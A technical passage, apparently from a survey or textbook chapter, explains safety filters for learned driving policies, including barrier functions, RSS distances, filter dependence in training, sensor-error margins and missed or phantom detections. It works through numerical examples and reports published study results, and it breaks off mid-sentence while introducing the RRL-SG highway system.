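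In other work on driving, "robust" refers to different properties. *Energy-Efficient Autonomous Driving with Adaptive Perception and Robust Decision* (2025) trains a policy in the CARLA simulator with an added term that makes its decisions less sensitive to errors in the state features. The transition probabilities are those of the simulator. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines reinforcement learning that gives weight to rare, very bad returns with a measure of disagreement between several trained networks, and corrects the resulting actions with a safety filter. Both approaches may improve driving, but low sensitivity to input errors, attention to bad returns and agreement between networks do not provide a lower bound for traffic whose transition probabilities differ from those in training.

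## Filtering a learned policy's actions: cruise control and road boundaries

A safety filter has a smaller task than a robust planner, which has to find a whole policy that copes with the worst traffic in its uncertainty set. The filter checks each command from an existing policy and changes it only if the vehicle could otherwise leave the set of safe states. It does not depend on how the policy chose the command, so engineers can put the same filter behind any neural network.

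### A small optimisation at every step

Let $a_{\mathrm{RL}}$ be the acceleration that the learned policy proposes. A filter that projects unsafe actions onto the nearest safe one solves

$$\min_{a}\ (a-a_{\mathrm{RL}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\in A_{\mathrm{safe}}(s),$$

where $A_{\mathrm{safe}}(s)$ contains the accelerations that keep the vehicle safe from state $s$. The difficulty lies in describing this set by a formula that a computer can evaluate many times a second. A control barrier function $h$ provides one. Suppose that the ego vehicle should always keep a time headway of at least 1.5 seconds. With $d$ for the gap and $v$ for the ego speed, the designer can choose

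$$h = d - 1.5\,v,$$

which is non-negative whenever the headway is long enough. To stop $h$ from becoming negative, the filter limits how fast it may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -0.5\,h.$$

With this rate constant of 0.5 per second, $h$ may fall at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m, and not at all when it is zero. If $h$ starts positive and the car always meets the condition, $h$ stays at or above its starting value times $e^{-0.5t}$, so it never reaches zero.

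The gap changes at the rate $v_{\mathrm{lead}}-v$ and the ego speed at the rate $a$, so $dh/dt = v_{\mathrm{lead}}-v-1.5a$. Solving the condition for the acceleration gives

$$a\ \le\ \frac{v_{\mathrm{lead}}-v+0.5\,h}{1.5}.$$

In the running example, the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s, 35 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. Then $h$ is 5 m, and the acceleration limit is (−5 + 2.5)/1.5, or about −1.67 m/s². If the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 1.67 m/s² instead. If the policy brakes at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the action unchanged. If the lead car holds 15 m/s and the policy keeps outputting positive accelerations, the required braking falls to 1.11 m/s² after one second and 0.74 m/s² after two. The ego vehicle ends up at 15 m/s, 22.5 m behind the lead car.

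In the same situation, the filter with a backup manoeuvre allowed the ego vehicle to hold 20 m/s for another second. The barrier filter acts earlier and more gently because it maintains a comfortable headway, not just enough distance to stop in time. If its rate constant were 1.0 per second instead of 0.5, the acceleration limit would be 0 m/s², so the ego vehicle could hold its speed now but would have to brake harder later.

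### Backup plans, reachable sets and the RSS distance

A predictive filter plans several steps ahead. It searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the policy's proposal, stays within the safety limits, and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as a standstill. The car carries out the first action and keeps the rest as a backup plan. If the search finds no new plan at the next step, the car follows the old one. A predictive filter takes more computation than a barrier condition, but the designer does not have to find a suitable function $h$.

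Reachable-set checks compute where the vehicles could be, given limits on what each can do. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines an action as safe if every state that could follow it is safe, and a state as safe only if a further sequence of safe actions exists from there. Suppose the lead driver in the example can brake at up to 6 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The lead car will be between 12 and 16 m beyond its current position after one second, and between 18 and 34 m after two. The range widens from 4 m to 16 m in one second, so if a check predicts far ahead, the positions another car might occupy soon fill the road. A check can avoid this by predicting only a short time ahead and then requiring a safe stop.

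Matthias Althoff's group developed such checks for road vehicles. In 2020, Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a method for verifying a car's plans while it drives, and in 2023 the group applied reachability analysis to reinforcement learning. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025) write in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* that barrier functions usually need less computation because they enter the optimisation as linear limits on the command.

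Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of explicit driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. Its basic rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

$$d_{\min}=v\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\mathrm{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v+a_{\mathrm{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_{\mathrm{lead}}^2}{2b_{\mathrm{lead}}}.$$

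The ego vehicle may still accelerate at $a_{\mathrm{acc}}$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The lead vehicle brakes at $b_{\mathrm{lead}}$ at most. For example, both cars might be travelling at 20 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a_{\mathrm{acc}} = 2$ m/s², $b = 6$ m/s² and $b_{\mathrm{lead}} = 8$ m/s². The ego vehicle then covers 10.25 m while reacting and 36.75 m while braking, and the lead vehicle takes 25 m to stop, so the minimum gap is 22.0 m.

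If a wet road cuts the ego vehicle's braking to 4 m/s², the required gap rises to 40.4 m. A fixed headway of 1.5 seconds would keep 30 m in both cases, which is 8 m more than the rule requires on the dry road and 10 m less than it requires on the wet one. The wet-road figure assumes that the lead car can still brake at 8 m/s². If the rain reduces the lead car's braking by the same third, to 5.3 m/s², a gap of 27.9 m is enough.

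*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying the RSS model do not collide with the vehicle in front. The proof also applies to program code derived from the model. Machine checking rules out mistakes in the reasoning, but the values for braking and reaction time must still come from outside the proof.

### A filtered cruise controller for a simulated truck

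In *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) applied a barrier filter to a simulated truck weighing between 5 and 10 tons. A learned policy chose the gear and wheel torque to save fuel, and the filter corrected the torque.

Their barrier function is the gap minus a fixed minimum distance, without the speed term of the running example. Torque affects acceleration, so it appears only after differentiating this function twice, and the condition becomes

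$$\frac{d^2h}{dt^2}\ \ge\ -0.2\,h-5\,\frac{dh}{dt}.$$

With these constants, a truck closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle at constant speed must start to slow when the gap is 125 m larger than the minimum. In the running example, the ego vehicle would start to slow at a gap of 40 m. The truck's filter is cautious partly because a heavy vehicle may lack the braking torque that the condition requires. Hailemichael and colleagues chose the constants by simulating an extreme case, in which the heaviest truck went downhill at top speed while the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could, and checking that the gap stayed above the minimum.

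They compared the filtered controller with a conventional feedback controller and with a policy that learned to keep its distance from penalties alone. For a 9-ton truck, fuel economy in miles per gallon and the average gap were:

| Controller | Highway mpg | Highway gap | Urban mpg | Urban gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 8.60 | 95 m | 6.80 | 42 m |
| Learned, with filter | 9.30 | 74 m | 7.35 | 39 m |
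| Learned, with penalties | 9.31 | 73 m | 7.38 | 38 m |

The truck did almost as well on fuel use and distance with the filter as without it. The 8% saving over the conventional controller came from learning, since the policy without a filter achieved it too. During training, the filter kept the truck from ever crashing or coming closer than the minimum distance, whereas the unfiltered policy had to violate that limit to learn from the penalties.

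The vehicle ahead followed standard speed profiles for urban and highway driving, which are a mild test of collision avoidance. The filter also uses the lead vehicle's acceleration, which a real truck would have to estimate. Hailemichael and colleagues left measurement noise and more varied traffic to future work.

### Keeping a car within the road

Cruise control needs only one distance and one command, while staying on a curved road also involves steering. Maps usually store the edge of a road as a chain of short straight lines. The distance to such a chain changes abruptly at its corners, but a barrier condition needs smooth rates of change. Xu, Che and Alrifaee smooth the direction of the edge from one corner to the next, so the distance varies smoothly.

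The filter covers the rectangular car with three overlapping circles and requires each circle to stay inside both road edges, which gives six barrier functions. At every step it computes the acceleration and steering rate closest to the policy's that satisfy these constraints. It weights a change in acceleration 30 times as heavily as a change in steering rate, so it mostly steers away from the edge instead of braking. The calculation takes less than 25 milliseconds, fast enough for 40 corrections a second.

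To give the filter plenty to correct, the researchers deliberately used an undertrained policy. They ran it five times for 30 seconds in each of four road layouts, putting the car back on the road after every collision with an edge:

| Road layout | Average collisions without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Map of a small-scale driving laboratory | 28.6 | 0 |
| Highway interchange | 26.2 | 0 |
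| Urban intersection | 11.0 | 0 |
| Artificial intersection with curved lanes | 7.0 | 0 |

In the first layout the unfiltered policy hit an edge about once a second, so the filter was correcting a policy that drove very poorly. But all the vehicles were simulated, including those on the laboratory map, and the filtered driving totalled only ten minutes. Xu and colleagues modelled cars 16 cm long that could accelerate or brake at 40 m/s², about five times what a full-size car can do on a dry road. Such strong acceleration and braking let a filter correct mistakes very late. The study reports no average speeds, so it does not show how much the corrections slowed the cars' progress.

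The simulation also had no other traffic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation can have no permitted command when the road narrows suddenly, especially if acceleration and steering are tightly limited. These limits are much tighter for a full-size car than in the simulation, so the absence of collisions is little evidence of how often the optimisation would fail in this way on a street.

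### Whether to train with the filter

An engineer can add a filter only after training or use it during training as well. Filtering during training prevents many crashes, but it also means the policy gets no data on what its overridden actions would have done. Suppose the car is approaching a slower one, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² but the filter brakes at 1.67 m/s². *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends crediting the outcome to the braking, because the car never carried out the proposal. Otherwise the policy may learn that accelerating towards a slower car is harmless.

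That lesson is correct as long as the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats the filter as part of the environment and proves that training in this filtered environment produces the best policy within the safety limits. The proof requires that the filter prevent every violation, restrict the policy no more than necessary, and be the same in training and in use. If safety means only avoiding collisions, the car-following filter above restricts the policy more than necessary, because it brakes in a case where the car could hold its speed for another second and still have room to stop.

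Policies do come to depend on their filters. Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (2020), in *ShieldNN*, tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, on a curved road with stationary pedestrians as obstacles. Their filter corrects only the steering. It keeps the car at least 7.7 m from a pedestrian when it points straight at them, and 4 m when it points away. They ran each policy for 200 episodes with the filter switched on and off:

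| Training | Hit an obstacle, filter on | Hit an obstacle, filter off | Track completed, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles, no filter | 0.5% | 99.5% | 8% |
| Obstacles, no filter | 0% | 8.5% | 95% |
| Obstacles and filter | 0% | 44% | 62% |

With the filter off, the policy trained with it hit obstacles five times as often as the policy trained without it. The policy trained with the filter had collided only three times during training, so it had little experience of what the filter was preventing. With the filter on, both policies avoided every obstacle, although 200 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of about 1.5%.

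Even with the filter on, the policy trained with it hit the curb in 30% of episodes by the end of training, compared with 8% for the policy trained without it. Ferlez and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which steers the car away from pedestrians and towards the side of the road. Its barrier function included the pedestrians but not the curb.

A newer experiment outside driving found the same dependence and a partial remedy. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles on a flat surface. Some policies trained with a filter, some with a reward for proposing actions that the filter would leave alone, and some with both. Success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

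| Training | Filter in use | No filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the safety reward removed most of this dependence. But the policy trained with both still failed in 7.3% of layouts without the filter, compared with 1.0% with it, so it had not fully learned the behavior the filter enforces. Once the safety reward was present, filtering during training raised the success rate without the filter by only 0.8 points, from 91.9% to 92.7%. Its main advantage was that the agent learned faster and avoided violations while learning.

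A barrier function can also serve purely as a training signal. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, trained several small simulated vehicles to cross an intersection together, with a penalty whenever their joint actions broke a barrier condition. No filter corrected the actions, but the researchers calculated how strongly one would have intervened: 1.3% for their best policy, 1.9% for the best policy with a penalty based on time to collision, and 10.0% with a penalty based on distance.

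The corresponding scores were 8.5, 7.7 and 4.5, counting one point for each completed crossing, minus one for each collision and a little for jerky driving. Once the researchers had tuned both, the barrier penalty scored only slightly higher than time to collision. It was much less sensitive to tuning, though, averaging 7.2 across all the settings tested, compared with −2.3 for time to collision. The study does not report collisions separately. Its vehicles also received one another's positions by radio, which vehicles in ordinary traffic do not.

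Keeping the filter in both stages can improve the driving. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a simulated car to drift around curves with its rear tyres at the limit of grip. The policy chose how sharply the car should turn, and a predictive filter adjusted this to keep the car within 1.5 m of its intended path. The average sideways error was 26% lower and the average heading error 42% lower than for the same planner with no filter in either stage. Training took 15% longer for the same number of episodes, but the filtered policy needed fewer episodes.

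Despite large corrections from the filter, the drifting car strayed so far from its path early in training that the researchers had to end episodes. The filter's ten-step prediction held the car's speed and rotation constant, and the plan did not have to end in a state where the car could remain safe. Zhou and colleagues suggest leaving the filter out after training when computing time is short. They did not test this, and the results of Ferlez and colleagues are a reason not to assume it would work.

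Work from autumn 2026 accepts this dependence on the filter and keeps it permanently. In the robot games of *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter searches for a nearby action that a learned safety network rates as safe, and switches to a learned fallback policy if it finds none. *FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the task policy as separate networks, so the task policy's reward contains no penalty for danger. It also keeps old unsafe experiences in memory, because a filter trained only on recent, safe behaviour might stop recognising dangers. Both approaches can handle systems for which nobody can write down a barrier function, but a learned filter can be wrong.

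For a car, the evidence favours leaving the filter on, however the policy was trained. If the filter might fail or switch off, the policy also needs a safety reward or some training without the filter, and engineers should test the policy with the filter disabled.

### What a guarantee presupposes

A filter's guarantee requires accurate sensor data, a correct model of the vehicle, valid assumptions about the limits of other drivers' behavior, enough braking and steering to carry out the corrections, and a safe starting state.

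Small errors in the vehicle model can break the guarantee. Ferlez and colleagues used a simplified model in which the front wheels turn instantly to the commanded angle. They attribute the few collisions that occurred with the filter to the difference between this model and the car in CARLA. In a real car, tyre wear, load and brake delays add to this difference.

The filter's guarantee depends on how hard the lead driver may brake and how hard the ego vehicle can brake. If the lead driver in the running example suddenly brakes at 6 m/s², a continuously updated barrier filter with a 1.5-second headway needs at most about 5.7 m/s² to keep $h$ positive, so the guarantee holds if the ego vehicle can also brake at 6 m/s². If worn tyres and a wet road limit the ego vehicle to 4 m/s² while the car ahead can still brake at 6 m/s², the filter soon requires more braking than the ego vehicle can deliver.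 Even if it brakes fully from then on, the ego vehicle hits the stationary lead car at about 2 m/s.

A state can be unsafe even when $h$ is non-negative. At 20 m/s and 30 m behind a stationary car, $h$ is exactly zero, but the barrier condition requires braking at 13.3 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 33.3 m to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. The designer has to exclude such states, for example by using a barrier function that includes the speed difference and the available braking. A car that comes around a bend and meets a stationary queue may already be in such a state before the filter can act.

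Other drivers can also put the ego vehicle outside the safe starting state. Suppose a car travelling at the same 20 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead. The barrier function $h$ drops at once to −15 m, and the condition requires it to rise at 7.5 m/s, which means braking at 5 m/s². If the driver who cut in keeps going at 20 m/s, no collision was imminent, but the car behind the ego vehicle now has to react to hard braking on an open road.

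## Safety filters when the sensors are wrong

When another car cuts in, the filter can measure that the gap has become too short. But a sensor error hides the problem, because the filter uses the same false reading as the policy. This is true even if the policy was trained to cope with such errors. In the running example, when the sensor reports a gap of 35 m instead of the true 32 m, the barrier filter still requires braking at only 1.67 m/s². The true value of $h$ is 2 m, which requires 2.67 m/s².

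If the error stays at 3 m, the filter enforces a 1.5-second headway on a reported gap that is 3 m longer than the true gap. Behind a car doing 15 m/s, the ego vehicle settles at 19.5 m instead of 22.5 m, a headway of 1.3 seconds. The shorter headway reduces the safety margin without causing a crash. But if the lead car stops and the policy keeps commanding forward motion, the filter lets the ego vehicle move until the reported gap is zero. The ego vehicle therefore hits the stationary car, at up to 2 m/s, when the reported gap is still 3 m.

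### Braking for the worst reading

If engineers know that the sensor never overstates the gap by more than 3 m, they can make the filter calculate with 32 m whenever it receives 35 m. The acceleration limit then falls from −1.67 to −2.67 m/s². If the sensor may also understate the closing speed by 1 m/s, the filter has to assume 6 m/s instead of 5 m/s, and the limit becomes

$$a\ \le\ \frac{-6+0.5\times 2}{1.5}\approx-3.33\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

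This margin makes the ego vehicle follow further back even when the sensor is accurate. Behind a car at a steady 15 m/s, it now follows at 27.5 m, which is 5 m more than the headway rule alone requires.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, turned this idea into a general method. Their filter receives an estimate $\hat x$ of the true state and a number $\epsilon$, the largest possible distance between the two. It permits a command $u$ only if

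$$L_f h(\hat x)+L_g h(\hat x)\,u+\alpha(h(\hat x))\ \ge\ \epsilon\,\big(c_1+c_2\lVert u\rVert\big).$$

On the left, $L_f h$ is the rate at which $h$ would change without any command, $L_g h\,u$ is the command's contribution, and $\alpha(h)$ is the fastest $h$ is allowed to fall, $0.5h$ in the running example. An ordinary barrier filter has zero on the right. The constant $c_1$ bounds how much a one-unit error can change the terms that do not involve the command, and $c_2$ bounds how much it can change the command's effect.

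In car following, $c_2$ is zero, because braking by 1 m/s² raises the rate of change of $h$ by 1.5 m/s whatever the gap. The effect of swerving, however, depends on where the obstacle is. Steering left helps if a pedestrian is to the right of the car's path but hurts if the pedestrian is to the left, so a strong steering command based on a wrong position adds risk of its own.

The general formula is cruder than the calculation above because it doesn't treat the two errors separately. It combines errors of 3 m and 1 m/s into a single distance of $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx3.16$ and multiplies this by $c_1=1.5$, which raises the braking requirement from 3.33 m/s² to 4.83 m/s².

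The formula is faster than an exact check, which would have to find the worst true state that fits the estimate for every candidate command. The margin replaces that search with one expression evaluated at the estimated state. The permitted commands also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two permitted commands is also permitted, so a solver can move steadily towards the best one without getting stuck. The resulting problem is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly. When acceleration is the only command, the problem reduces to a single inequality.

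### Where the error bound comes from

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, whose position and tilt a learned model estimated from camera images. With an error allowance of 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway within its safety limits, while an ordinary filter did not. The largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, slightly over the allowance. They point out that machine learning researchers mostly analyse average errors, whereas their filter needs an error limit that holds in every state. A camera system that misjudges gaps by 0.5 m on average may still occasionally be wrong by 10 m.

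Radar makes the bound easier to justify, because part of the bound follows from the sensor's resolution. Radar also measures closing speed directly through the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of a wave reflected from a moving object. In *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026) built a filter that uses this measurement for a small four-legged robot. They added up the worst errors in distance, closing speed, direction and the robot's own speed, and predicted that the robot would stop 0.758 m from an obstacle. In ten trials, it stopped 0.777 m away on average.

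Their simulations compared Doppler readings with closing speeds that two Kalman filters, a standard tracking method, estimated from successive distances. In 508 encounters with approaching objects, the robot came too close twice with Doppler readings, 15 times with one Kalman filter and 25 times with the other. Without the error margin, it came too close in all 508. The Kalman filters did worse mainly because their estimates lag when an object changes speed. In the car example, if the lead driver brakes at 6 m/s² and the estimate lags by a quarter of a second, the estimated closing speed is 1.5 m/s too low, which exceeds the 1 m/s error margin. The robot walked at only 0.2 m/s, so the study is better evidence for the method than for any particular margin for a car.

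### More braking than the tyres can give

A car-following filter could compensate for any known error by braking harder if braking were unlimited. Suppose the ego vehicle's braking is again limited to 4 m/s², and the sensor reports a gap of 30 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s. The ordinary filter requires 3.33 m/s², which is within the limit, but adding the error margin raises the requirement to 5 m/s², which exceeds it.

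The best the ego vehicle can then do is brake fully at 4 m/s², which is enough to avoid a collision if the lead driver keeps going. If the lead driver brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle hits the lead car at about 3 m/s assuming the sensor readings were correct, or at about 7 m/s if the true gap was 27 m and the true closing speed was 6 m/s.

When no command meets all the constraints, the filter's optimisation program returns none. Dean and colleagues note that engineers usually add a slack variable, which lets the program break the safety condition at a high penalty. The vehicle then always receives a command, but not necessarily a safe one. Mootz and colleagues excluded 52 of their original 560 encounters from their comparison of sensors because the robot could not have kept its distance even by backing away at full speed from the start. Such encounters still matter on a road,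 so the vehicle's speed and following distance must leave enough braking in reserve before the filter needs it.

### Guarding against errors without freezing

Later methods were meant to be less cautious than the 2020 formula. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses a margin with two adjustable settings, though large settings make the commands fluctuate sharply. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the margin while the vehicle moves and demonstrates this on a tracked vehicle. Another approach looks for one command that is safe for every possible true state. The vehicle can get stuck in front of an obstacle, because some of those states call for passing on the left and others on the right.

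Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, present a compromise, the drift-measurement-robust (DMR) filter. It assumes the worst possible state when calculating what happens without a command, but uses the estimated state to calculate the command's effect. Its guarantee can therefore fail only if it misjudges the command's effect, and a quick calculation afterwards can often certify that this did not happen. A second version, the neural (NMR) filter, has no formal guarantee. It replaces the worst-case search with a network that outputs the margin. They first train the network to imitate the DMR filter, then train it further in simulation to reduce unnecessary caution.

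The first test system was a double integrator, a point that can accelerate in any direction on a flat surface. It had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. Rober and colleagues gave each run a constant error of up to ε metres in position and half that number in speed, with ε between 0 and 0.5. Neither new filter allowed a collision in 1,000 runs at each of the six error levels. The method of Daş and colleagues also prevented all collisions up to ε = 0.2, but not at 0.3 or above.

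The second system was a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, whose state consists of 12 numbers. It also had to respect limits on tilt and altitude:

| Filter | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.1 | Unsafe runs, ε = 0.3 | Time to goal, ε = 0.3 | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 0.1% | 17.7% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Margin adjusted online | 0% | 15.7% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
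| One command for all states | 0% | 0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

On the quadrotor, the filter that seeks one command for all states was as safe as the new filters. It took about 2% longer than DMR to reach the goal and timed out in 2% of runs, so DMR's main advantage on the quadrotor is that it computes 20 times faster. On the double integrator, the reduction in stalling was much clearer.

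The DMR calculation transfers exactly to car following. Braking has the same effect on $h$ in every state, so the one error the method does not protect against is zero, and the worst case is a gap 3 m shorter with a closing speed 1 m/s higher. This gives the −3.33 m/s² calculated above, and the guarantee holds in full as long as the tyres can brake that hard. The calculation transfers less easily to swerving around a pedestrian, because a car cannot accelerate sideways at will and the obstacles in these tests never moved.

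The network's success also depends on how similar the tests were to its training. Both the training and the simulated tests used constant errors. A harder trial used a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted by up to 18% of the distance walked, plus a 15 cm offset. The ordinary filter hit an obstacle in three of ten runs and the NMR filter in none. If both filters were equally safe, the ordinary filter would still have all three collisions by chance about one time in ten.

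### Obstacles beyond the sensor's range

A barrier condition normally requires the distance to every obstacle, however far away. In *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, Smaili and Berkane (2025) activate the condition only within sensing range. Their first filter multiplies the whole condition by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as the obstacle comes closer. But multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not change which commands satisfy it, so the condition still takes full effect as soon as the factor exceeds 0.

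Their second filter phases in the correction itself. In the running example, $h$ is 5 m. If phasing starts when $h$ is 10 m and the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter applies half of the usual correction, so the car brakes at 0.33 m/s² instead of 1.67 m/s². The ride is smoother, but the car has to brake harder later.

Smaili and Berkane prove that both filters keep the vehicle safe, but the proof puts no limit on braking and assumes exact measurements once an obstacle is in range. A real car must drive slowly enough to stop within its detection range. If fog reduces that range to 50 m, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop for a stationary object from at most 24.5 m/s (88 km/h), even if it reacts instantly. The tests used a simulated ground robot and a simulated drone, without noise or missed objects.

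### Pedestrians the sensors miss and obstacles that are not there

All these margins depend on the filter having a reading with a limited error. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no reading to correct. The radar filter of Mootz and colleagues passes the policy's command unchanged when the list of detections is empty. Allowing for an unlimited error in the pedestrian's position would not help, because then no speed above zero would be safe anywhere.

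*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) therefore treats failed detections separately and works with the probability of detecting a hazard in each new measurement. If that probability is 90% and the measurements are independent, five in a row will all miss the hazard only once in 100,000 cases. But a detector that fails to recognise someone pushing a bicycle in one frame will probably fail in the next, so five misses in a row could be far more common than that.

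A phantom obstacle causes the opposite problem, unnecessary braking. If the sensor reports a stationary object 40 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the barrier condition requires braking at 10 m/s², so the car brakes as hard as it can. The margin for errors of 3 m and 1 m/s raises the requirement to 11.7 m/s². A larger margin protects better against misplaced objects but makes the response to phantoms worse.

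In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) inserted both kinds of error, missing objects and phantoms, into a simulated car with cruise control and automatic emergency braking. When the lead vehicle vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car collided in 27.3% of runs. It treated the returning vehicle as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. Phantoms triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, although most phantoms lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

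Simple countermeasures helped. Slowing down when detections became unstable reduced the collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames cut false emergency braking by 63.7%. At ten frames a second, however, this rule delays braking for a real obstacle by 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

These figures are rough evidence. Ganiuly and colleagues do not name their simulator, and they contradict themselves by reporting that braking without sensor errors never exceeded 6.0 m/s² and that it exceeded 6.5 m/s² in 4.8% of cases. They also tested rule-based controllers, not barrier filters. The mechanism is still plausible for any filter that stops tracking an object as soon as the detector loses it.

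### A second detector

One way to handle perception errors is to give the safety filter its own sensor and detection program. *Perception Simplex* (2022) pairs a learned driving system with a simple lidar detector that stops the car if the learned system has missed an obstacle in its path. The detector provably finds any obstacle whose height $y$ at distance $x$ satisfies $y\ge kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If $k$ were 0.01 and $b$ were 0.2 m, for example, the guarantee would cover a person 1.7 m tall up to 150 m away, but an object 0.5 m high only up to 30 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² would then be guaranteed to stop in time for the low object only at speeds below about 19 m/s.

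*Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which builds on this design, notes that the older system can detect an object but not identify it, and can respond only with a full stop. A phantom object in the lidar data would therefore stop the car.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on whether the two fail independently. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, independent sensors both miss one in a million. If a tenth of each sensor's misses have a cause that makes the other miss too, both miss about one in 10,000. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists such causes, including software that freezes or delays the data and calibration faults that shift positions while every sensor still appears to work normally.

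Recorded driving can show how often this happens. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on public driving data, and sorts the labelled objects by whether both, one or neither detects them. Using both detectors would not help with the objects that neither detects. The method also cannot count objects that the human labellers missed.

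Missed objects may still be a small part of the total risk. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), failures of the driving policy dominate because perception rarely fails. In one of its settings, the policy fails in one in a million hazards that it detects in time and one in 1,000 that it detects late or misses. At those rates, late or missed detections would account for most failures only if they affected more than about one hazard in 1,000. The study assumes these rates rather than measuring them on roads.

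### Hidden areas and statistical bounds

A car can also slow down for people it cannot detect. If a parked van hides a pedestrian who might step out 15 m ahead, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² must drive at no more than 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) to be able to stop in time. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) derives such speed limits from where hypothetical vehicles in hidden areas could go. Its method plans both an exploratory path and a fallback path, and the paper reports safer and faster driving in simulations and in real-world experiments at intersections with blocked views.

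Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, also use what the car does not see. If a cyclist approaching behind a hedge would have appeared by now, the planner can rule that cyclist out and drive less cautiously. They guarantee collision avoidance and demonstrate the method in a simulated scene. However, these planners need to know which areas are hidden. They do not protect a pedestrian in plain view whom the detector misses, because the car treats that area as empty.

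Statistical methods replace an assumed error bound with one measured from data. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares detected obstacles with their true shapes and calculates how much each detected outline must grow to cover the real object. With 99 such examples, the 95th smallest enlargement would cover the next obstacle with a probability of at least 95%, provided the obstacle came from the same conditions as the examples. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the bound vary with the state, so that large errors in one situation do not force the same caution everywhere.

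A 95% bound is weaker than the absolute bound in the barrier proofs. If 95% of gap readings were accurate to within 3 m, a sensor taking ten readings a second would exceed that error once every two seconds on average. The examples also don't cover unfamiliar conditions. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses this problem by adapting the filter when measurements differ from the training data. An obstacle that the detector missed has no outline to enlarge, so a statistical guarantee must also count missed objects as errors.

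## Combining all three: from a simulated highway to a laboratory robot

*Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) presents RRL-SG (robust reinforcement learning with safety guarantees), a highway-driving system that was an early attempt to combine the three families of methods. He, Huang and Lv submitted the paper in October 2022, and it appeared online in November 2023. They also developed DARRL, the older method in the left-turn studies.

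RRL-SG's policy receives 15 numbers: the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and lane, and the distance and relative speed of each of the six nearest vehicles. It chooses among five actions: accelerating at 1.47 m/s², braking at 2 m/s², keeping the current state, and changing lanes left or right.

### Policy, critic, adversary and mask

Besides the policy, RRL-SG trains a critic, which estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action, and an adversary. For every state, the adversary outputs a change to the readings, $\Delta_o$, and a probability distribution, $\Delta_d$. The objective is

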